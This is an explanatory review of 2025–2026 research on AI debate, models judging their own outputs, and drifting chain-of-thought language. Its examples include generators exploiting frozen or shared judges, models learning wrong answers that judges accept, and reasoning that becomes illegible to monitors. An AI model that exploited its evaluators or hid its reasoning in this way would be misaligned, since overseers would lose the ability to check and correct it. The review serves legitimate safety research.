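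Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not to small scale. The experiment does not establish this, because the models were small, the debates short and the labels noisy. A frozen, well-calibrated estimator would help separate these possible causes, and Guan and Hou recommend training one before the two players learn together.

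### Can a model judge stand in for a person?

Every judge in these training experiments was a model. This is less of a concern if models and people respond to arguments in similar ways. Carro, Mester and colleagues compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training in debate, argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 human participants gave an answer, took part in one of several procedures and answered again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

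Among participants who read a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who instead questioned a single expert model, it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers also gave the debates to models:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
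| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Every model in the table was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so these numbers don't show that people are better judges. A judge that starts at 90% accuracy has little room to improve. More worrying, debate can mislead a model that started with the right answer, as happened with Gemma.

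To make the starting points more similar, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, a gain closer to the human one, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Being told to hold a belief is different from believing it, and a model may stick to its instruction whatever the arguments are.

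Adding judges improved accuracy more for humans than for models. With votes weighted by confidence, the accuracy of human groups rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, while groups of identical models gained little from voting. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, a copy that alone held the right answer abandoned it more often than a copy that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one. In groups of different models, this pattern reversed. Several copies of one judge are therefore a poor safeguard against its systematic errors, because the copies share those errors and can also persuade each other of them.

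*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate helps a model judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. When DeepMind's weakened judge accepted Bob's bluffs, it had often failed to check them.

The evidence that a model can stand in for a person is therefore mixed. Training against a small verifier did make maths solutions easier for people to check. But the 2026 comparison gives average accuracies, which don't show whether the same debates would persuade both a person and a model. Neither human study tested people on debates from models trained to persuade a model judge, where an argument is most likely to work on the model and not on a person.

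### Training both sides without known answers

No published debate experiment appears to have trained a judge and debaters together without known answers or labels from outside the game. The experiments that come closest each lack part of this:

| Experiment | Judge while the arguers trained | Labels used to train the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Retrained every round | Known answers |
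| Kim and Lee | Retrained every round | Known answers |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Fixed | Earlier human verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Fixed | None |
| Guan and Hou | Updated every iteration | Votes of larger models |

The prover–estimator experiment is the closest match because its labels were other models' opinions. Those models were not trained alongside the prover and the estimator, so a private code between the two could not have changed the labels.

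*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system for detecting scam videos that trains both a debater and a judge, apparently with reference labels. A debater may argue differently about videos it has trained on than about new ones, and the judge could learn from that difference. To prevent this, the researchers trained one debater on each half of the videos, had it write debates about the other half, and trained the judge on those debates.

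*Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) trains a model without known answers, but it has no separate judge. Several models debate a question, and the answer they agree on becomes the label. A student model earns reward for giving that answer, then replaces its earlier version in the group. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the student learns it and brings it to the next debate.

Kirchner and colleagues deferred training without trusted labels to future work, suggesting that a verifier might learn from how consistent a model's answers are or how convincing its solutions are. Both signals come from the models being trained, so a mistake the models share could score as well as a correct answer.

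## Judges that learn from their own verdicts, 2025–2026

Kirchner and colleagues left training on a judge's own labels to future work, and several teams have since done it. In the most closed version, one model writes answers, judges them and learns from its verdicts. In a looser version, developers retrain a judge on labels it produced earlier.

As in debate, training a judge on its own verdicts can strengthen its bias for a meaningless marker. An invented example shows when outside labels prevent this. Suppose the marker earns a bonus of 1 point, developers repeatedly refit the judge on its own verdicts, and each refit multiplies the bonus by *k*. Now suppose a share *q* of the labels comes from an outside source that ignores the marker, so that each refit multiplies the bonus by (1 − *q*)*k* instead. The bonus dies out only if (1 − *q*)*k* is below 1. With *k* = 1.25, this requires more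 than 20% outside labels:

| Share of outside labels | Multiplier per refit | Bonus after ten refits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 9.3 points |
| 10% | 1.125 | 3.2 points |
| 20% | 1 | 1 point |
| 30% | 0.875 | 0.26 points |

In practice, *k* would change during training, and growth would stop once every argument contained the marker. The outside labels also help only if their source ignores the marker. If developers never refit the judge, the bonus stays at 1 point, but arguers can still learn to collect it every time, as the critic in DeepMind's debate experiments did with a fixed judge.

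### An image generator that scores its own pictures

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) measured both kinds of damage. Their main model, Scale-RAE, draws pictures from text prompts and answers questions about pictures, using many of the same parameters for both. It can therefore score a picture before turning it into pixels. The reward is the score it gives the word "Yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt.

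The experiment tests every combination of two judges and two rewards. A *shared* judge uses the model's current parameters, which change as the generator trains, while a *frozen* judge keeps the original ones. The reward measures either how well a picture matches the prompt or, as a control, how well the model can restore a picture after the researchers add noise to it. All four versions train the same parts of the generator. The researchers also prevent training from directly adjusting the judge to give higher scores, so a shared judge changes only as a side effect of training the generator.

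GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, gave these results:

| Reward | Judge | Change in GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Match with prompt | Frozen | −7.6 points |
| Match with prompt | Shared | −9.4 points |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 points |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 points |

Chen and Pan use the term *self-verifier capture* for a rise in the model's own score while independent measures of quality fall. With the frozen judge, the only possible cause is *exploiting*, in which the generator finds pictures that the judge overrates. The pictures remained varied and looked normal but no longer matched their prompts. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. A person with the prompt could see these mistakes immediately.

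A shared judge also allows *rewriting*, in which training the generator damages the judge. To test for this, the researchers prepared pairs of good and bad pictures for the same prompts before training, then had the judge score them again at intervals. They measured the probability that the judge ranked a good picture above a bad one (the AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing. It stayed at 0.812 for the frozen judge but fell to 0.630 for the shared judge. Because the pictures were the same each time, the drop must have come from changes in the judge.

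Exploiting the judge caused most of the harm, since 7.6 of the 9.4 points were lost even with a frozen judge. It is less clear whether rewriting the judge produces a private code. A shared judge might come to accept vans as trucks, much as translation agents came to use "punk" for "child". If each run changed its judge differently, swapping judges between runs, as in cross-play, would reveal the difference.

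A frozen judge can also become outdated. As the generator changed, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried to update the judge by retraining it on new pictures, using its own scores as the labels, and then freezing it again, over five rounds of 2,000 training steps each. Agreement with the panel recovered after each refresh but declined again within every round, and peak agreement fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. These refreshes resemble the refits in the invented example with no outside labels, although the generator's continued drift also contributed to the decline.

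### A locked judge and a few outside scores

The repair treats the two problems separately. For the first 250 steps, the judge changes along with the generator. After that, a frozen copy of the judge provides all of the reward. Freezing the judge removed 89% of the effect of sharing, but quality still fell because the generator could exploit the frozen copy.

To counter this, an outside panel of three models trained on human preferences scores about one picture in sixteen, and its score replaces the judge's for those pictures. A picture is a good candidate for this check if the still-changing judge scores it much higher than the locked copy does. The training program also uses the differences between the panel's scores and the locked judge's to correct the rewards of pictures the panel doesn't score. Finally, the locked judge scores each picture at several levels of added noise, which makes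 it harder to earn reward through some detail of the finished picture.

| Source of reward | Pictures scored from outside | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 0.495 |
| Locked judge | None | 0.449 |
| Locked judge and panel, finished picture only | 1 in 16 | 0.544 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 0.602 |
| Panel alone | All | 0.515 |
| Separate vision-language model alone | All | 0.560 |

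The panel did worse when it scored every picture. Its own scores rose about four times as much in that run as under the full method, which suggests that the generator had begun to exploit the panel too. An outside judge that is itself a model is an imperfect anchor, and relying on it less sometimes works better.

One picture in sixteen is 6.25%, well below the 20% threshold in the invented example. That threshold doesn't apply here, because locking the judge prevents the refits that would amplify its bias.

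The method also worked on Show-o2, a stronger generator with a different design. With a frozen judge and no outside scores, its GenEval score fell from 0.730 to 0.694, while the full method raised it to 0.792.

### Wrong answers that other judges accept

Text models can exploit their own judgments in a similar way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B write four answers to each question in a set of school maths problems, then accept or reject each answer without seeing the correct one. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. To measure the effect, Zhou used a *hidden-anchor audit*, which compares the model's answers with correct ones that are never used in training or shown to the judge.

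On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The rise in approval therefore came from the judge's reward, not from the training method in general.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. The judge's approval rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of 80 points. When the model could reason before answering, it began at 83.6% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The experiment shows what can happen when a model is working near the limit of its ability, but it doesn't establish how large the gap usually is.

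To find out whether the model had learned a code that only its own judge accepted, Zhou gave the answers to other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

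Llama and Gemma had no part in the training, so they could not have learned a private code. The original Qwen judge, frozen before training, was also fooled more often. Zhou concludes that the models share a blind spot, in that when they see an answer, they judge how plausible it looks. The new errors were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Still, acceptance rose by 25 percentage points for the model's own judge and by only 9 for Llama, so some of what the model learned may work mainly on Qwen judges.

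A panel of judges offers limited protection against such errors. When Zhou rewarded a model's answers only if all three judges accepted them, the model learned to produce errors that satisfied all three, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers, with its rate rising from 56% to 85%.

Inflation is not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, approval rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A developer who ran it only once could easily have concluded that the method was safe. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that was adjusted beforehand so that its scores matched the probability of a correct answer, and that did not train alongside the model it scored. Across 25,600 answers written during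 training, the average reward it gave never exceeded the model's true accuracy.

### Committing to an answer first

When Zhou instructed the judge to recompute each solution independently and reject the answer if in doubt, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, even though the proposed answer was in view the whole time.

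A judge that has seen a proposed answer can let its own calculation follow it, and then report that the two agree. If it settles on an answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of them when it reasons, so the limit is about 7%, or 70 out of 1,000 wrong answers. At the measured rates, it would accept 12 out of 1,000 after committing to its own answer first and 719 when only told to recompute, which is too many for it to have been calculating independently.

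Zhou also tried hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem, and used the resulting verdicts as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

These results depend on a judge that can solve the problem. In this experiment the judge could reason and the writer couldn't, so a developer could have used the judge's answers as labels. On programming tasks, Zhou let each judge choose among 16 programs and measured how far its approval exceeded the rate at which the chosen programs passed their tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer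 alone, where this safeguard is weakest. The procedure also needs answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers.

### A judge that favoured "must"

Moral arguments have no such answer to compare against. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model at Google DeepMind to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. They hoped that rewarding the model for better arguments would also improve its moral judgments.

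For each dilemma, the model writes eight arguments from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism. It then judges every pair in both orders, making 56 comparisons. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. Arguments that win more comparisons earn more reward, minus a penalty for length. Because the same model writes and judges, every update changes both the writer and the judge.

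The reward favoured a particular style of language. "Must" and "should" became much more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Sentences grew shorter and simpler. The answers shifted from explaining why a claim held to announcing what people were obliged to do. Necessity words such as "must" were more strongly associated with reward than any other feature the researchers measured. But not every change followed the reward. Bullet points became more common even though the judge slightly disfavoured them.

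De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by people. On the 6,433 pairs where it gave a consistent preference both before and after training, its agreement with people barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of all pairs on which it declared a tie or changed its preference when the arguments were reordered rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. A developer who tracked only agreement on pairs with a consistent preference would have missed this deterioration.

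As an adviser, the same model became more consistent but not more accurate. On ambiguous moral questions, reversing the order of the options changed its decision in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often.

"Must" keeps its ordinary meaning, like the capitals in DeepMind's debates, so this is more a persuasive style than a private code. The researchers trained two more versions, one on invented dilemmas and one with a reward that also shaped the model's private reasoning. About 70% of the style changes recurred in each. An arbitrary convention would be more likely to differ between runs, but all three runs started from the same model and could have inherited a common preference.

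The study doesn't establish that self-judging caused the change, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained the model against a fixed judge, which might have rewarded the same register. People also didn't evaluate the arguments the model wrote during training.

### One letter for unrelated questions

Developers can also dispense with verdicts and reward a model for agreeing with itself. In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question several times and earns reward for the most common answer. For a question with two possible answers and three attempts, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push towards one answer as

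*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *p* is that answer's current probability. At *p* = 0.6 the push is 0.048, at 0.5 it is zero and at 0.4 it is −0.048. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer is ahead. The formula contains nothing about which answer is correct.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained a small language model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, rewarding answers that agreed with its other attempts. The questions were unrelated, but in collapsed runs the model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. If the correct options were spread evenly over the ten letters, a model that always chose C would agree with itself every time and be right on 10% of questions. Any other letter would earn the same reward, and the choice no longer depends on the question, which makes it an almost purely arbitrary convention.

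Ordinary self-reinforcement explains why a model becomes fixed on some answer to each question, but not why it chooses the same letter for every question. Ding attributes the shared letter to parameters that affect many questions, such as a general preference for one letter. With *N* questions, a parameter that affects only one question gets 1/*N* of the training signal, while a shared parameter gets the signal from all *N*. If the shared preference grows fast enough before the individual answers become fixed, it overrides them.

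Adding questions can therefore make training fail. In one of Ding's simulations, the model started with about a 62% preference for one of two answers on every question, with half the questions favoring each answer. Collapse onto a single answer became more likely than not at about 536 questions. Doubling the strength of the shared parameter cut that threshold to roughly a fifth of its original value. Models that started confident enough did not collapse with any number of questions, because their individual answers were already hard to shift.

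Ding also tested the explanation on a small neural network that had to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network never collapsed when its design cancelled any preference that was the same for all inputs, but it collapsed again when Ding restored such a preference. The theory was less accurate for individual networks, which collapsed more often than it implied.

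A reward for using both answers equally often kept the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the sums. Checking whether a model always picks the same letter would therefore miss some arbitrary conventions that form in the same way.

More varied answers don't by themselves correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question, any incentive that treats all answers alike leaves their order of probability unchanged. Such an incentive can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the most probable. In a test on 128 maths problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right from 56.1% to 71.0%, but lowered the chance that a single attempt was right from 48.1% to 36.5%. Correcting a wrong majority takes a signal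 that distinguishes between the answers, such as a verifier's judgment.

### When updating the judge helps

Two teams have added such a verifier to majority-vote training without using known answers. In both methods, one model uses the same parameters to solve problems and verify solutions. Neither method failed, which suggests that self-judging does not always lead to capture.

In *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each maths problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. The model then checks solutions that reached this answer, and training uses the problem only if most of the checks pass. As the verifier, the model learns to accept the most common answer and reject the rarest. With voting alone, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% to 80% during training. With the verifier, it stayed above 90%. In another model, the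 verifier's accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, adjust the procedure to how strongly the model agrees with itself:

1. If at least 60% of its answers agree, the most common answer becomes the label for both the solver and the verifier.
2. If between 40% and 60% agree, the most common answer trains the solver, and the verifier is not used.
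3. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the five most common answers by substituting them back into the problem. The most popular answer that passes becomes the label. If none passes, training skips the problem.

The verifier loses more reward for accepting an answer labeled wrong than for rejecting one labeled right. The solver also gets a small bonus for solutions of unusual length, to keep its methods varied.

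Li and colleagues then compared this method with a version whose verifier never changed. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), these were the results:

| Verifier | One attempt correct | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Updated with the solver | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| Frozen | 9.8% | 28.8% |

The frozen verifier also did worse on the other four benchmarks, and its error rate rose above 35% as the solver improved. This agrees with Chen and Pan's finding that a frozen judge becomes outdated. The studies' results differ on whether updating the judge from inside the loop helps, probably because their labels come from different sources.

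Chen and Pan refreshed their judge using its own scores as labels, so overrating one picture trained it to overrate similar ones. Zhou's model was likewise rewarded for whatever its judge accepted. In the two maths methods, most of the verifier's labels come from counting how often each answer to a problem appears, before the verifier reads any of the solutions. If the verifier favours solutions that begin with "Clearly", this doesn't directly change which answer is most common. In the terms of the invented example, these vote counts partly serve as outside labels, even though they come from the same model.

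That works only if the vote is usually right. Strong agreement on a maths problem is useful evidence because correct calculations lead to the same number, while mistakes often lead to different ones. There is no comparable reason for good pictures or moral arguments to agree. When agreement is weak, the verifier's choices become its own labels, but Li and colleagues give these problems less weight when they update the verifier, and skip those on which no answer passes.

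The comparison doesn't show which of these features matters most. Li and colleagues found that equal penalties for both kinds of mistake led to more false acceptances, so the heavier penalty seems to help. Freezing the verifier also removes practice at checking solutions, and that practice may make the model better at solving problems because both roles use the same parameters. A fairer test would keep the practice but use a frozen copy for the verdicts. The methods also remain vulnerable to mistakes that most attempts share. In Pan and colleagues' main example, 12% of the labels were still wrong at the end of training.

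### Starting from expert scores

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system that combined human labels with labels it produced itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another to verify them. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict their scores.

The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts also rate the verifier's criticisms, and used the ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the flaws exist and justify the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

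As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. A proof gets the lowest score from any of its analyses if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave that score. It gets full marks if the meta-verifier confirms no reported flaw. The researchers discard the remaining cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in quality checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

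So the verifier learned from its own analyses, but only after a second model, trained on expert ratings, had filtered them. This tied it to human judgment much more closely than the self-refresh in the image experiment did, though the published results don't show how long that tie would last without further human checks. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so people could read and check the arguments that satisfied the verifier.

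## Unreadable reasoning and the cost of keeping it readable, 2024–2026

Language can also drift when a model writes only for its own use. A *reasoning model* writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Developers train such models largely by *reinforcement learning with verifiable reward* (RLVR). In the simplest version, a program compares the final answer with a known one, gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and ignores the chain of thought.

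The model still rereads its earlier reasoning steps when it writes the next one, so the same network is both sender and receiver in the signalling game, and every update changes both. If the model writes "the dog costs $50" and later treats this as the price of grooming the dog, it can still reach the right answer and earn full reward, because the correct labels constrain its answer but not the words it uses to get there.

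Reward can also preserve words that do nothing, as it did with Facebook's negotiating bots, because each training update reinforces everything in a successful attempt. Odd text in a chain of thought may therefore be a private code that hides something from an overseer, or just clutter that mostly wastes her time.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese.

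*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes two measures DeepSeek added to keep the reasoning of its next model, R1, readable. The model first imitated a large collection of worked reasoning, some of it R1-Zero output that human annotators had corrected. Reinforcement learning then included an extra reward for keeping to one language.

DeepSeek measured how the language reward affected performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model, smaller than R1-Zero, with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model trained with the reward scored about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, higher than R1-Zero, but it had also been through more training, so comparing the two doesn't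 isolate the effect of the language reward.

Sullivan and Koller cite this case as evidence that keeping language readable harms performance, but a slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak support. They also doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it and a reader of both languages could follow the text. Like any anchor on form, the reward doesn't check what the model means by its words.

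### Gibberish that came from the server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) seemed to offer stronger evidence of a private code. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, Jose found nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably harmed the models' performance. If so, the models were using text that people couldn't read.

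The results for R1 have not held up well. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each. The only change was the company whose servers ran the model. GPT-4o graded how illegible each chain of thought was:

| | Jose's provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
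| Highly illegible (above 7) | 29.4% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the rerun, the shared data gave a lower share than the 29.4% Jose published, but the gap between providers is large either way. On the questions where the first provider's text was least readable, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second provider's. The most likely explanation is that the first provider had set up the model badly, so that it sometimes produced near-random words. If so, those words came from how the model was run rather than from its training.

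In the comments, Jose accepted that bad setups had contaminated the results, and added that the grader may have marked some text as illegible when it was only hard to follow. But he thought there was still some evidence that models use illegible text. He pointed out that such text could help a model more than writing nothing, even if clear text would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction and suspected that R1's gibberish didn't help at all, but had not tested this.

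Strange language in OpenAI's models is harder to attribute to server problems. nostalgebraist reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often starts such questions in odd but readable prose and then becomes unintelligible, while a properly configured R1 stays fluent. A comment from the forum debate around *The unintelligibility is ours* gives the example "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is more efficient than English, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded it for sounding human.

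METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found similar language in GPT-5. One excerpt, which Sullivan and Koller reproduce, contains "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" a few lines before the ordinary "Now final code steps". An excerpt can't show whether the strange lines helped the model reason.

*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) reports limited evidence that the model used less non-standard language than the earlier GPT-5, so it may have been easier to read. It was also slightly more capable, succeeding half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Greater ability did not visibly bring stranger language in this case, but one comparison can't settle much, especially with no account of what OpenAI changed in training.

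### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller set out to explain why reward on answers lets language drift when imitation of examples does not. They treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y*, given a prompt *x*. A second distribution, *P*, describes what people would write. Drift is the KL divergence of the model from human language, averaged over prompts that people might give:

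LD(π) = E*ₓ* [ Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) log ( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of *z* and *y*. Drift grows when the model gives low probability to things that people write. Nobody can calculate *P*, so the definition is useful only in proofs.

The expected reward *R*(π) is the probability that the model gives the answer in the training data. Sullivan and Koller represent training by reward as any sequence of models π₀, …, π*ₙ* in which *R* never falls, and supervised training as any sequence in which the model never gets worse at predicting a fixed set of examples. They prove three results:

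1. Reward training allows unlimited drift. From any starting model, sup LD(π*ₙ*) = ∞, where the supremum (sup) is the least upper bound over all such sequences.
2. Supervised training does not. For any starting model and set of examples, there is a finite γ such that sup LD(π*ₙ*) ≤ γ.
3. Any limit on drift limits reward. For every ε ≥ 0 there is a larger δ such that the best model with LD(π) ≤ δ earns more than the best model with LD(π) ≤ ε.

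The proof of the first result uses a hypothetical model that always writes the text people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting one never lowers reward, but drift grows without limit. Real training algorithms need not follow that path. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and say that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reward-trained one.

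The second result holds because a model that keeps predicting its examples can't give ordinary text a vanishing probability. But the ceiling may be very high, because the bound in the proof grows with the largest ratio between the probability that people write a text and its probability under the training examples. If some text is a million times as likely to come from people as from the training examples, γ is about a million or more. Though finite, a bound that large would permit almost any drift a reader might worry about.

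### Does readable language have to cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusion from the third theorem, that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the most capable models with RLVR. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it concerns answers and doesn't address the wording of the chain of thought.

The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore earns less than the maximum reward, and mixing in a little of the highest-reward model raises its reward. If the finite-drift model was already the best within its drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

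Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever working they wrote first. A model writes exactly the working that people would write, with the same probabilities, and only becomes surer of the right answer:

| Model's chance of the right answer | Drift in the working | Total drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.14 |
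| 99.9% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 0 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 0 | Infinite |

As the theorem states, a limit on total drift limits this model's reward, even though its written reasoning never changes. In the same mathematical setting, a limit on drift in the reasoning alone would not reduce its reward, because the model could keep its human text and put all its probability on the right answer.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, humanlike working is mostly wrong too. If a model kept writing such working but gave correct answers, the text would no longer mean what it used to. This is a fair point about oversight, since overseers couldn't use the working to learn how the model reached its answer.

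However, the model could also write correct working in plain English, which the definition still counts as drift if people rarely manage it. Suppose people find a certain proof once in 1,000 attempts and the model writes it 999 times in 1,000. Its drift is at least 6.9, far above any finite figure in the table, even if every sentence of the proof is clear. The theorem shows that a model can't be as accurate as possible while also reproducing people's errors, but it doesn't establish whether the model has to write unclearly.

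The theorem also doesn't establish how much performance is lost by keeping reasoning readable. In the table, reward rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point as drift rises from 0.37 to 1.06. Sullivan and Koller say they don't establish how steep the trade-off is and that it probably depends on the task. They also ran no experiment on it. Measured losses range from DeepSeek's slight drop on coding to the much larger legibility tax on OpenAI's helpful prover, and each depends on the method developers used to keep the text readable.

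### Can models from the same start read one another?

Sullivan and Koller tested whether reward training produces more drift than supervised training. They used three small base models, Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters each and Qwen with 1.5 billion, and a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. They trained each model with RLVR in five runs with different random seeds and to imitate the solutions in another five, for 30 runs in total.

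They couldn't measure drift itself, so they measured how easily other models could follow the working. Their test builds partly on work by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, who note that models increasingly read one another's reasoning, for example to monitor it. It works like this:

1. A trained model writes its working and an answer to a new problem.
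2. The researchers cut the working off at ten points, from the very start to 90% of the way through.
3. Another model reads each fragment, without the problem, and guesses the answer that the first model went on to give. A guess counts if it matches that answer, right or wrong.

Three small chat models from different developers served as outside readers. In a second version, the readers were the four other runs of the same model, trained with the same method. This resembles cross-play, except that the runs read each other's output instead of playing together.

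The last two columns below give the area between the readability curves for reward-trained and supervised runs, at each run's best checkpoint. A negative number means the reward-trained runs were harder to read.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Outside readers | Readers from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
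| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs were less readable than supervised runs, both to outsiders and to one another. The supervised runs were also more accurate, but the difference in readability remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. They conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If they are right, an overseer can't count on a second model with the same starting point and training data to interpret the first.

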